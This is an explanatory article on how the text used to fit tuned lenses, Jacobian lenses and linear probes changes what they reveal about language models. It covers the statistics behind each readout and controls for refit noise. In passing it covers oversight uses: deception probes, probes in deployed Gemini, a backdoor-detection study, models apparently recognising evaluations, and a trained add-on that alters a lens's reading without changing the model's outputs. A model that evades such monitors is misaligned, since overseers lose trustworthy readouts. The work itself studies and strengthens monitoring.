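# How calibration text affects what tuned lenses, Jacobian lenses and linear probes reveal about language models

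## What a fitted readout is and where its calibration text comes from

Tuned lenses, Jacobian lenses and linear probes are tools for reading a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between taking in text and producing it. People can't interpret these numbers just by looking at them. The two kinds of lens turn an activation into a ranked list of words, and a probe turns it into a score for one property, such as dishonesty. Researchers use these tools to look for things that the model's own text leaves out, such as an unstated step in its reasoning. All three tools must first be fitted on a body of text, called the calibration text. Papers usually cover the choice of this text in a line or two of an appendix, and researchers have only recently begun to test how much it matters.

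### The residual stream and the logit lens

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector holds little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer and holds the model's prediction of the next token by the last, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens. The model then multiplies the last layer's vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

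The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's usual normalisation and unembedding matrix to the vector from a middle layer to show which tokens score highest there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a schematic example in which a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B, which C would naturally continue. Under the logit lens, C might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6, rise through the later layers, and rank first at the end.

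The logit lens has no fitted part and so no calibration text, which makes it a useful baseline. But it is less reliable as a result, because it assumes that a middle layer stores information in the same format as the last one. The documentation of FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* software explains that representations may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens failed on several model families. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others, by around 4 to 5 bits in most layers relative to the model's final output.

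### Three fitted readouts

A tuned lens adds a translation step before the unembedding. Each layer gets its own affine map (a matrix and an offset), trained to bring the decoded result as close as possible to the model's own final prediction on the same text, so the text needs no labels. Belrose and colleagues start from a map that changes nothing and train for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in all.

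A Jacobian lens also has one matrix per layer, but no training target. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here records how much a small change in each number in an earlier vector would change each number in the final-layer vector. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many passages, counting effects on the current position and on all later ones. They average because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with whatever use that prompt makes of the concept. The averaged matrix maps an activation to the final layer, where the unembedding decodes it into a ranked list of words. The top-ranked words are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, across the contexts in the sample.

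The two targets lead to different readings of the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues tried all three lenses on a question whose answer, red, depends on first working out the planet Mars. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below about 58 per cent of the model's depth. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent onward, displacing the intermediate step, roughly as expected from a map trained only to match the final answer.

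A linear probe is a single direction in activation space, and its score measures how far an activation points that way. Researchers fit it to predict the labels of examples that have a property and examples that lack it. In a typical case, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) used logistic regression on model responses that GPT-4o had marked as honest or deceptive, after dropping the ambiguous ones. Probes take little compute to run, and according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google team has added them to production deployments of Gemini.

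A good probe score shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with column addition. Probes for whether a carry enters a column averaged 71 to 74 per cent accuracy at the end of the prompt, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. But shifting an activation along the probe's direction, towards the opposite carry, affected the model's answer no more than shifting it along random directions. The test covered only one token and one layer at a time, so it could have missed a carry mechanism spread across several tokens or layers.

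### Calibration text and its namesakes

Calibration text is the text used to fit a readout. It has no standard name in the literature. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) call it the fitting corpus in *Sparse Readout Prism*, while *REVEAL* (2026), a study of traces from AI agents, uses the term "lens-calibration corpus".

Calibration text differs from input text, which is the prompt or transcript whose activations the finished readout is applied to. For example, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fitted a Jacobian lens for Qwen3-8B on 24 generic chain-of-thought texts (written-out reasoning), each cut to 128 tokens. It then applied the lens to responses about false facts and counted how many of the top ten tokens were words like "untrue" or "bogus", in English or Chinese. The 24 texts are the calibration text and the responses are the input text. Different responses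 should give different readings, but it is harder to say what would happen to the readings if the responses stayed the same and the 24 texts were replaced.

A probe used as an alarm needs another set of examples to set the threshold score that triggers it. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) reports recall at a 1 per cent false positive rate. This is the share of positive examples that score above a threshold exceeded by only 1 per cent of negative examples. The negatives used to set this threshold can differ from those used to fit the probe. Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms without changing how the probe ranks examples, whereas refitting the probe on other text can change the ranking. AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, does not depend on the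 threshold.

Calibration text has little to do with the statistical sense of "calibration", in which a forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Of the three lenses that Gurnee and colleagues compared, the Jacobian lens was the worst at matching the model's actual next-token probabilities. They regard this as desirable because they did not build the lens to anticipate the output.

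### The text in use

Gurnee and colleagues fitted the original Jacobian lenses on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, sampled from a "pretraining-like distribution", meaning text similar to what language models are first trained on. The total of 128,000 tokens is about a five-hundredth of what a tuned lens is fitted on. They varied the number of sequences from 1 to 1,000 and found that the lens outperformed both alternatives with as few as ten, with modest gains after that. Restricting the distribution and leaving out some token positions, such as the first several in each sequence, brought no meaningful improvement. These results offer limited reassurance. The tests measured how often a lens recovered a known intermediate concept and how much the model's output changed when the lens's direction for that concept was removed. Two lenses could score the same on both and still rank different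 words first for a particular activation.

Others have mostly used less text, probably partly because fitting takes so much compute. He et al. used about 11 GPU-hours to fit a lens for a 9-billion-parameter model on 100 prompts, and estimate that the full 1,000 would take about 110 GPU-hours. According to the notes for Anthropic's published code, reproduced on CodeKK's *jacobian-lens* page, a lens fitted on about 100 prompts is usable.

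For the text itself, the common choice is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Convenience probably explains this too. One set of lenses on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, comes with its fitting code, and the code takes 100 prompts from a WikiText loader among the examples in Anthropic's own library. anicka, in *Jacobian lens for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct*, likewise used a script from Anthropic's repository that draws on WikiText. The amounts vary a good deal:

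- The *prabodha-lenses* on Hugging Face include several for small instruction-tuned models with only 16 prompts each.
- A DeepSeek coding model in Hugging Face's *jspace-lenses* got 40 prompts, at about nine minutes per prompt on a laptop.
- Hugging Face's *jspace lenses*, a separate collection, covers five models with 75 or 100 prompts each. One of the five is an "abliterated" Gemma 4, a version altered to suppress refusals.
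- *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a research paper, keeps to the original size, with the same 1,000 WikiText prompts for all three of its models.

Some lenses are fitted on text from the wider web. Hugging Face's *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* was fitted on 1,000 prompts from FineWeb, a filtered web crawl, and He and colleagues took 100 texts per language from C4, another filtered crawl, for their main comparison. In other cases the source is unclear. The card for a Llama 3.1 lens in a different *jspace-lenses* collection on Hugging Face describes the text only as "1000 diverse prompts". Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, but the collection's card on Hugging Face does not name the text used to fit them. This matters for research because researchers also use ready-made lenses. *REVEAL* links to the Neuronpedia collection and treats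 lens fitting as an external prerequisite.

Many of these are chat models, which normally receive conversations in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that open and close each speaker's turn. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, reports that its 100 WikiText prompts for Qwen3.5-0.8B were raw text without a template. The other WikiText cards don't mention a template. If they also used raw text, the average behind each of these lenses comes from encyclopaedia passages about a paragraph long, with no assistant turns, even though people apply the lenses to conversations.

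The published tuned lenses were also trained on pretraining-style text, in longer pieces of 2,048 tokens. Belrose and colleagues used part of each model's own pretraining validation set where they could get it. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation set, so for those models they used the validation set of the Pile, a large open training corpus. A member of the OPT team helped them train on OPT's private validation set. The lenses for LLaMA 13B and for Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, used a sample of RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data, so even the chat model's lens was trained on general pretraining text. Record-keeping is a little better than for Jacobian lenses, because the maintainers ask anyone who contributes a lens to state the dataset (Tuned Lens, *Training and evaluating lenses*).

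Probes cannot be fitted on unlabelled text such as Wikipedia, because they need examples marked as, say, honest or deceptive. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, notes that the training data is almost always synthetic, written by a second language model, because labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts that people most want to monitor. Checkervarty used between 10 and 590 such conversations to fit probes for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and failures to follow instructions. Tyagi and Heimersheim used a single positive example and 340 negatives from MASK, an honesty benchmark. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly under neutral prompting, so that a false answer under pressure would count as dishonesty and not as ignorance. Without that filter, the same procedure could have produced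 a probe for factual error. Choosing a probe's calibration text therefore partly defines what the probe measures, whereas fitting a lens on generic prose involves no comparable step.

Changing the calibration text can change the reading of a fixed activation. He et al. found a case where a Jacobian lens fitted on English ranked "London" first and one fitted on Chinese ranked the city's Chinese name first, an effect they call corpus conditionality. How large such changes are, how they compare with the ordinary disagreement between refits, and whether they extend beyond the choice of language are separate questions.

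The other question is whether the dependence is greater on inputs that involve deception, refusal or harmful requests. Gurnee and colleagues have used the Jacobian lens to audit models for safety. In some test scenarios, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared at intermediate layers, and they interpret this as the model recognising an evaluation. They fitted their default lens on general pretraining-like text. For future work, He and colleagues suggest varying how often the calibration text discusses oversight and checking whether such inferences hold up on identical activations.

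## What each method estimates, and how the text enters the formula

A readout fitted on a sample of text estimates a population quantity, the value the fit would converge to with unlimited text of the same kind. For all the readouts here, the kind of text is part of that quantity's definition. Two people who fit the same lens to the same model on different kinds of text can therefore get different maps, even with plenty of data and no mistakes.

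Let h be the residual-stream vector at a middle layer, and let y = f(h) be the final-layer vector that the later layers compute from it. (The later layers also use other token positions through attention, which we ignore at first for simplicity.) E[·] is an average over the calibration text. Over that text, h has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which shows how much each number in h varies and how the numbers vary together. U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's final normalisation.

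### Three lenses

With matrix A and offset b, the tuned lens decodes h into next-token probabilities q(h) = softmax(U norm(Ah + b)), where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Let m(h) be the model's own final probabilities. Belrose and colleagues choose A and b to minimise

E[ KL( m(h) ‖ q(h) ) ].

KL divergence measures how far q is from m, and is zero only when the two match. The offset b accounts for what the later layers add on average.

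The calibration text determines which activations enter this formula and how heavily each token's error is weighted. When q is close to m, the divergence is about half the variance of the lens's logit errors across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability under the model. Errors on tokens with very low probability add almost nothing to the divergence, so a fit on English encyclopaedia articles does little to correct the scores of Chinese words.

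A ridge lens has the same affine form but a simpler target, the final-layer vector itself. It minimises

E[ ‖y − (Wh + b)‖² ] + λ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and λ sets how heavily the fit penalises large entries. The solution is

W = Cov(y, h) (Σ + λI)⁻¹ and b = E[y] − Wμ,

where Cov(y, h) is the table of covariances between the entries of y and those of h, and I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares. Every term except λ and I is an average over the calibration text.

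The penalty adds to the calibration text's influence by shrinking the slope most along directions that vary least in that text. It multiplies the slope by v/(v + λ) along a principal direction of Σ with variance v, where a principal direction is one whose variation is uncorrelated with variation in the others. With λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90 per cent of its slope, while one with variance 0.1 keeps about 9 per cent. If a concept rarely appears in the calibration text, the lens may lose most of the slope along its direction, even though the model uses the concept heavily on other text.

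The Jacobian lens, which has no target, uses the matrix

J = E[ ∂y(t′) / ∂h(t) ],

where t and t′ are token positions, and the average runs over prompts and over all pairs with t′ at or after t. The lens decodes h as softmax(U norm(Jh)), with no offset. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, describes the contrast with the tuned lens as one between a causal measure and a correlational objective. Tuned and ridge lenses can use anything in h that tends to accompany a certain output. The Jacobian lens counts only how the output would move if h moved slightly.

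How the effects are averaged also matters. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gives every prompt equal weight, averages over starting positions within each prompt, and sums the effects on later positions. Summing instead of averaging over pairs only rescales J if all prompts are the same length, and the normalisation removes that scale. If the lengths differ, a sum tends to give long prompts more influence, because their positions have more later positions to affect.

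Large derivatives also affect J more than small ones. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the squared size of the derivative for each pair of positions and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. A few passages could therefore affect J far more than their share of the text would suggest.

### Two probes

A probe scores an activation h as w·h, the sum of the entries of h weighted by those of w. Two common choices of w are computed from the mean activations over the positive examples, μ₊, and the negative examples, μ₋. Let δ = μ₊ − μ₋.

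- The difference-of-means probe uses w = δ.
- The whitened version uses w = S⁻¹δ, where S is the covariance of h within each class, pooled over the two classes. This gives less weight to directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

Suppose h has two uncorrelated entries and δ = (1, 1), so the class means differ by 1 in each entry. If the within-class variances are 1 and 100, perhaps because the second entry also varies with the length of the reply, whitening gives weights of 1 and 0.01. On calibration text where replies are about the same length, the second variance might be 1, and the weights would then be equal even though the class means are the same.

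Whitening also connects probes to the ridge lens. Regressing a label coded as 1 or 0 on h by ordinary least squares gives a slope in the direction S⁻¹δ. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) note in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, in one dimension, the difference between class means determines the regression coefficient up to a rescaling. A few hundred examples are too few to estimate and invert the covariance of vectors with thousands of entries, so a whitened probe trained on so few needs a penalty like λ, which again shrinks low-variance directions.

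Probes average over the text of each class separately, so anything else that differs between the classes, such as topic, also goes into δ.

### When the text drops out

If the later layers were exactly affine, with y = Mh + k for a fixed matrix M and vector k, the choice of calibration text would make no difference beyond sampling error. The derivative would be M everywhere, so its average would be M on any text. Least squares without a penalty would recover W = M and b = k. For the tuned lens, A = M and b = k would give zero divergence on every input, so no other decoded result could fit better on any text.

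The tuned lens needs a weaker condition. The later layers may be nonlinear, as long as some A and b reproduce the model's final probabilities on every input. Statisticians call a fit well specified when the fitted form can be exactly right in this way, and misspecified when it can't. Similarly, a logistic-regression probe recovers the same weights from any sufficiently varied text if the log-odds of the label are a fixed linear function of h.

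The difference-of-means probe lacks this protection. When both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same covariance S, the correct weights are S⁻¹δ, so δ equals S times the correct weights. Changing S therefore generally changes the direction of δ, even if the relationship between activations and labels stays the same.

All of this assumes that the text makes the activations vary in every relevant direction. Guo and colleagues prove that observed activations and outputs do not determine the slope along a direction in which the activations never vary, because functions that agree at every observed point can have any slope in that direction. A regression's estimate of that slope therefore depends on a penalty or a starting value. A Jacobian can still measure the slope because it differentiates the model directly.

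The later layers of a real model contain attention, normalisation and other nonlinear steps, so no single affine map can match them on every input. The calibration text determines which inputs the fitted map approximates well. Adding more text of the same kind reduces sampling error, roughly in proportion to the square root of the amount of text, but it doesn't change which inputs the map is fitted to.

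In Qwen3.5-9B, He and colleagues found that two Jacobian lenses, one fitted on 100 English texts and one fitted on 100 Chinese texts, ranked different tokens first on 51 to 80 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer. With 300 texts in each language, the range barely changed, at 54 to 79 per cent. Tripling the text should cut sampling error by about 40 per cent, so this suggests that sampling error is not the main cause of the disagreement.

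### A worked example

The simplest misspecified case has a single input and a single output. Let f(h) = h², and suppose the calibration activations are Gaussian with mean a and variance 1. The derivative is 2h, which averages 2a. The least-squares slope is also 2a, and the intercept is 1 − a². Both methods therefore give a slope of 2 for text whose activations average 1, and −2 for text whose activations average −1. The intercept is zero in both cases, so the Jacobian lens's lack of an offset makes no difference here.

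For the same activation, h = 0.5, one map gives 1 and the other gives −1, while the true value is 0.25. If the output were one token's lead over another, the two maps would rank the tokens in opposite orders.

Pooling the two texts might seem like the obvious fix. This table compares the three least-squares maps, including their mean squared errors on each kind of text:

| Calibration text | Fitted map | Reading at h = 0.5 | Error on text centred on 1 | Error on text centred on −1 |
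|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 1 | 2h | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Centred on −1 | −2h | −1 | 34 | 2 |
| Equal mixture | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The slopes cancel in the mixture, leaving a constant. This constant fits the two kinds of text together better than either original map does, but it is further from the truth at h = 0.5 than both. The average derivative over the mixture is zero, so a Jacobian map with no offset would output 0 for every activation.

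More data makes each estimate more accurate but doesn't remove the difference between the two texts. The estimated average derivative for either text is typically off by about 0.2 with 100 independent samples and by about 0.02 with 10,000, but the two average derivatives still differ by 4.

### The score identity and Stein's lemma

The average derivative and the least-squares slope came out the same because of Stein's lemma, a classical result that Yan and colleagues use to connect the Jacobian lens to least squares. The derivation also shows how the text enters an average derivative.

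Start with one dimension, and let p(h) be the density of activations over the calibration text, which is high where activations are common. The average derivative is

E[f′(h)] = ∫ f′(h) p(h) dh.

Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p:

∫ f′(h) p(h) dh = −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh.

This step needs a smooth density and a function f that grows slowly enough for f(h)p(h) to vanish at both extremes. Next, define s(h) = p′(h)/p(h), the slope of the log-density. Statisticians call this the score, which has nothing to do with the scores that a lens gives to tokens. Since p′(h) = s(h)p(h),

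E[f′(h)] = −E[f(h) s(h)].

This is the score identity. For vectors the same argument works one entry at a time and gives

E[∂f/∂h] = −E[ f(h) s(h)ᵀ ],

where s(h) is now the gradient of log p(h). There are no derivatives of the model on the right-hand side. The average Jacobian depends on the model's outputs and on how the density of activations rises and falls, and the density comes from the calibration text.

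For a Gaussian, the log-density is a constant minus ½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ). Its gradient is therefore linear, s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this into the identity gives

E[∂f/∂h] = E[ f(h)(h − μ)ᵀ ] Σ⁻¹ = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹,

which is the ridge lens's matrix W with λ = 0. This is Stein's lemma. For Gaussian activations, the average Jacobian is exactly the least-squares slope, however nonlinear f is. A method that never looks at a target thus gives the same matrix as one that does nothing but fit a target.

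The lemma equates two slopes on the same text, but both can still depend on that text. In the h² example, the activations are Gaussian and the two methods agree exactly, yet the slope they give changes sign with the mean.

### Heavy tails

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that this argument relies on the Gaussian form of the lemma, and transformer activations are far from Gaussian. They have heavy tails (extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian), and a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Ostrow and colleagues instead explain the lens by how strong a direction's effects are and how consistent across positions and contexts.

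Heavier tails in the activation distribution can change the least-squares slope without changing the average derivative. For example, let f(h) = h³, where the activations have mean 0 and variance 1. The average derivative is E[3h²] = 3 for any such distribution. The least-squares slope is E[h⁴], which is 3 for a Gaussian but 6 for a Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with heavier tails.

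So the exact equality fails for real activations. The score identity survives, since it holds for any density that meets the smoothness and growth conditions. Yan and colleagues also use it to derive the size of the gap. Let r(h) = s(h) + Σ⁻¹(h − μ), the part of the score that a Gaussian would not have. Then

W − J = E[ (f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ ],

with W again the slope for λ = 0. The gap is zero if the activations are Gaussian, and also if f is affine. Otherwise it depends on whether the model's outputs vary together with the departures from a Gaussian shape. In Qwen3-8B, the non-Gaussian gap shrank towards the final layer, and so did the error that remains even for the best linear map. This is plausible, because fewer nonlinear steps remain between a late layer and the output.

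Each matrix is an average over the calibration text, whether or not the two matrices agree, so both depend on the text even without the Gaussian assumption. Without that assumption, however, we have no grounds for treating a Jacobian lens as a least-squares fit, or for assuming that a change of text will affect both matrices in the same way.

### Other positions and unexplored directions

The lenses also differ in how they treat other token positions, which y = f(h) left out. Suppose y = Mh + Ng, where g is the activations at other positions and N is a second fixed matrix. The derivative with respect to h is M on any text. The least-squares slope is M + N Cov(g, h) Σ⁻¹, where the second term is the effect of g on y that can be linearly predicted from h.

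In a French passage, for example, the vector h at one position differs from its English counterpart, and so do the vectors around it. A regression on h alone attributes the effects of all these vectors to h. A ridge lens can therefore depend on the text even when the later layers are exactly linear, if the text changes how the vectors at different positions correlate. The tuned lens has the same problem because it also reads one position at a time.

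Guo and colleagues call this the omitted-variable term, and give an exact formula that separates it from the non-Gaussian gap. They also compared regressions with gradients on features from sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many components, only a few of them active at once. For four combinations of model and autoencoder, the regression coefficient was typically tens to hundreds of times larger than the average gradient along the same feature. When they removed a single feature and the output changed, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and regressions in 17 to 35 per cent. These regressions used one feature at a time, so each coefficient also included the effects of correlated features. A full ridge lens, which uses the whole vector, should do better.

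In the nearest test on lenses themselves, He and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens and a ridge lens to Qwen3.5-9B on the same English text. The two lenses' top tokens differed on 92 per cent of prompts at layer 21, 62 per cent at layer 24, and 49 per cent at layers 26 and 29. These results are consistent with a gap that narrows towards the output. But heavy tails, other positions, the ridge penalty and the missing offset could all contribute to the differences, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

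The score identity assumes that the density p(h) is positive everywhere, but real activations probably lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) splits the average Jacobian into a part along this surface and a part pointing off it. The part along the surface obeys a version of the score identity with extra terms for the surface's curvature and edges. The part pointing off it depends on how the model would respond to activations that its inputs never produce.

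They prove that, under mild conditions, one could change the off-surface part almost arbitrarily without changing the function anywhere on the surface. To test this in a real network, they trained a small add-on for LLaMA-3.2 3B. On one sentence, "banana" fell to rank 83 in the Jacobian lens and the unrelated word "toaster" rose to first. The model's most likely continuation stayed the same, and its output probabilities barely changed.

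This took deliberate training, and Mackey and colleagues stress that the off-surface part is not arbitrary in ordinary models. Removing it made the lens substantially worse at recovering known intermediate concepts, so that part evidently carries useful information. Still, the calibration text and the model's outputs on it do not fully determine a Jacobian lens. Two models could behave almost identically on every passage used for fitting and still give different readings.

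## How to tell a real change in a readout from noise

Two lenses fitted on different passages never match exactly, even when the passages come from the same corpus, because each fit averages over a finite sample. If a lens fitted on Wikipedia and one fitted on chat transcripts give different readings, part of the difference would probably also appear between two lenses fitted on different Wikipedia passages. A lens fitted on 24 passages also has more sampling error than one fitted on 1,000, so a comparison that changes both the kind and the amount of text doesn't show which change caused the result.

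### The refit control

To separate a real change from noise, researchers can fit each readout at least twice on separate samples of the same kind of calibration text, using the same amount of text in every fit. The difference between fits on the same kind of text is the refit noise. A change in the kind of text has a detectable effect only if it alters the readout by more than the refit noise.

He and colleagues ran this control on Ministral-3-8B. They fitted two lenses on non-overlapping sets of 100 English texts and two on sets of 100 Chinese texts, then applied all four to the same activations from 80 prompts. Lenses fitted on the same language ranked different tokens first on 1 to 10 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 64 to 100 per cent for lenses fitted on different languages. The researchers had no second sample of the same size in either language for Qwen3.5-9B,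 so its figures lack this baseline. Their comparison of 100 with 300 texts on that model tested only the effect of the amount of text.

For a Jacobian lens it is possible to subtract the noise. Let J_A and J_B be the matrices that unlimited text of kinds A and B would give, and let Ĵ_A and Ĵ_B be fits on independent samples. Write ‖·‖² for the sum of squared entries. The sampling errors average to zero, so

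E‖Ĵ_A − Ĵ_B‖² = ‖J_A − J_B‖² + e_A + e_B,

where e_A and e_B are the expected squared errors of the two fits. Two independent fits on text A differ by 2e_A on average, and two on text B by 2e_B. Subtracting half of each therefore leaves an estimate of the real difference. If the squared distance is 5 between the kinds, 1 between the two fits on A and 3 between the two fits on B, the estimate is 5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 3. Top-token disagreement has no equally simple correction, so the usual approach is to report the two rates side by side.

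The samples have to be independent for this to work. Positions within one passage share a topic and an author, so splitting a passage between two samples makes the refits look more alike than they should. Comparing a half-sample fit with the full fit has the same problem, because the full sample contains the half. For a plain average, the squared distance between a half-sample fit and the full fit is a quarter of the squared distance between the two half-sample fits.

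Refitting on the same text is just as necessary as a control when changing the text seems to make no difference. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), a study of attention heads (the components that move information between token positions), measures each head's effect separately on two halves of the evaluation text and correlates the two sets of measurements across heads. It classes effects with a correlation below 0.3 as unresolvable, and does not treat a weak association with such an effect as evidence of no association. Likewise, if refits on the same text disagreed on 60 per cent of top tokens and fits on different text disagreed on 62 per cent, noise could be hiding a real effect of the text.

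### Five measures of change

How large a change looks depends on what one measures. Five measures are in use:

- Matrix distance is the size of the difference between two maps, ‖J₁ − J₂‖, usually as a share of ‖J₁‖.
- Subspace overlap compares the k most important directions of each map. If P and Q hold these directions as perpendicular unit vectors, the overlap is ‖PᵀQ‖²/k. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones in d dimensions.
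- Top-token disagreement is the share of activations for which two lenses rank different tokens first.
- A benchmark score measures how well a lens does at a task with known answers. Gurnee and colleagues use pass@k, the share of known intermediate concepts that appear among the top k tokens at any layer.
- Causal effect is how much the model's output changes when an experimenter removes or swaps a direction that the lens supplies.

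Matrix distance and top-token disagreement can give opposite results for the same pair of lenses. Doubling every entry of J produces a matrix distance of 100 per cent but doesn't change the ranking of tokens, because the final normalisation removes the scale. If the top two tokens' scores differ by only 0.1, a tiny change in the matrix can reverse their order, but if they differ by 5, it would take a much larger change. Top-token disagreement therefore depends partly on how close the top scores are on the chosen input text.

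Comparing the lenses' matrices also misses differences in their offsets. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's and logit lens's directions for the same token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Yet the two lenses almost never ranked the same token first. Nearly all of the difference in their readings came from the tuned lens's offset. Two tuned lenses fitted on different text could likewise have similar matrices but give different readings because their offsets differ.

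Subspace overlap can exaggerate a difference when several directions are about equally important. Suppose the output's sensitivities to three perpendicular directions are 1, 0.50 and 0.49, and a lens keeps the top two. A slight change in the sample could reverse the ranking of the second and third. The overlap would then drop from 1 to 0.5, although the new pair captures a total sensitivity of 1.49 instead of 1.50.

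Looking at groups of related tokens instead of single tokens doesn't always reduce the noise. He and colleagues split each top token's score into contributions from features. These features are directions, learned from the unembedding, that favour groups of related tokens. At layer 22 of Ministral, their two Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 10 per cent of prompts, but the feature contributing most to the score differed on 16 per cent. At the later layers, the two rates were within a few percentage points.

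Benchmark scores can hide changes that cancel out across prompts. Two lenses that each recover 70 of 100 concepts could disagree about as many as 60 of them, if each misses a different 30. Scores that combine many readings can be even more stable. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) uses a Jacobian lens to compute a latent knowledge support (LSS) score. When the calibration text changed, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.964 to 0.990. Taking the activations from the whole question instead of the final input token lowered the correlation to between 0.161 and 0.561. The choice of text therefore affected how cases ranked by LSS much less than the choice of position did. But a rank correlation doesn't change if every score shifts by the same amount, so an alarm with a fixed threshold might still behave differently.

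A lens can score better without being more informative. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, tested how highly a Jacobian lens ranked GPT-2's own next token. The lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. When the author kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in the lens's matrix, it beat the logit lens at 7 of the 11. But across the 60 test prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of nine generic filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well by ranking them highly regardless of the activation.

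One safeguard is to compare each target word with similar words that have no reason to appear. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* did this for concepts that a prompt told the model to think about. The concepts scored no better than the similar words, with a difference of at most 0.01 on every model.

The test prompts are also a sample, so a disagreement rate of 10 per cent measured on 80 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, the Jacobian lens identified 25 prompts as cases of suppressed knowledge and the logit lens identified 21. In all four disagreements, only the Jacobian lens identified suppressed knowledge. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so the result does not establish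 a difference between the lenses. Only testing more prompts, rather than refitting the lens, can reduce this uncertainty.

### How much text is enough

In GPT-2-medium, the sampling error of Jacobian lenses fitted on 128-token WikiText passages followed the square-root rule, under which halving the error takes four times as many prompts. With the same number of prompts, the error at layer 4 was about four times the error at layer 20, so matching layer 20's error at layer 4 would take about 16 times as many prompts, or 1,600 instead of 100. Derivatives from layer 4 probably vary more between passages because 20 layers follow it, compared with four after layer 20.

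By the same rule, the 24 texts used to fit the lens in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* would give about twice the sampling error of 100 similar texts, and about 6.5 times that of 1,000. The study fitted the lens once, on the original model, and used it to read every model. It averaged its count of falsity words over whole responses and many facts. Averaging over more responses reduces the noise from variation between responses, but not the error in the lens, which is the same every time.

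Checking that the running average has settled is a weaker test than refitting, because the average can appear to have stopped moving while its error is still much larger than its last step. The thousandth prompt typically moves the average by about a thousandth of the spread between single prompts, but the remaining error is about a thirtieth of that spread, some 30 times larger.

Benchmark scores level off well before the matrix does. Gurnee and colleagues' lens beat its two rivals with only ten sequences. If the square-root rule holds for so few sequences, the matrix from ten has ten times the sampling error of the matrix from 1,000. Ten sequences may therefore be enough to show that the method works but too few to tell whether a particular word's rank depends on the kind of text.

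The most detailed measurements of fit stability come from a vision model. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, used a Jacobian lens to predict how different two images look to people. They averaged JᵀJ over 100 photographs, where J records how an image encoder's output responds to an early layer, and kept the 64 directions (out of 384) with the strongest effect. They then refitted the lens on fewer images or with a different target, and recorded its overlap with the original and its average rank correlation with human ratings on two datasets:

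| Refit | Overlap with the 100-image lens | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 images | 0.877 | 0.913 |
| 25 images | 0.916 | 0.914 |
| Half-samples of 50 images | 0.935–0.963 | 0.913–0.914 |
| Different output target | 0.510 | about 0.88 |

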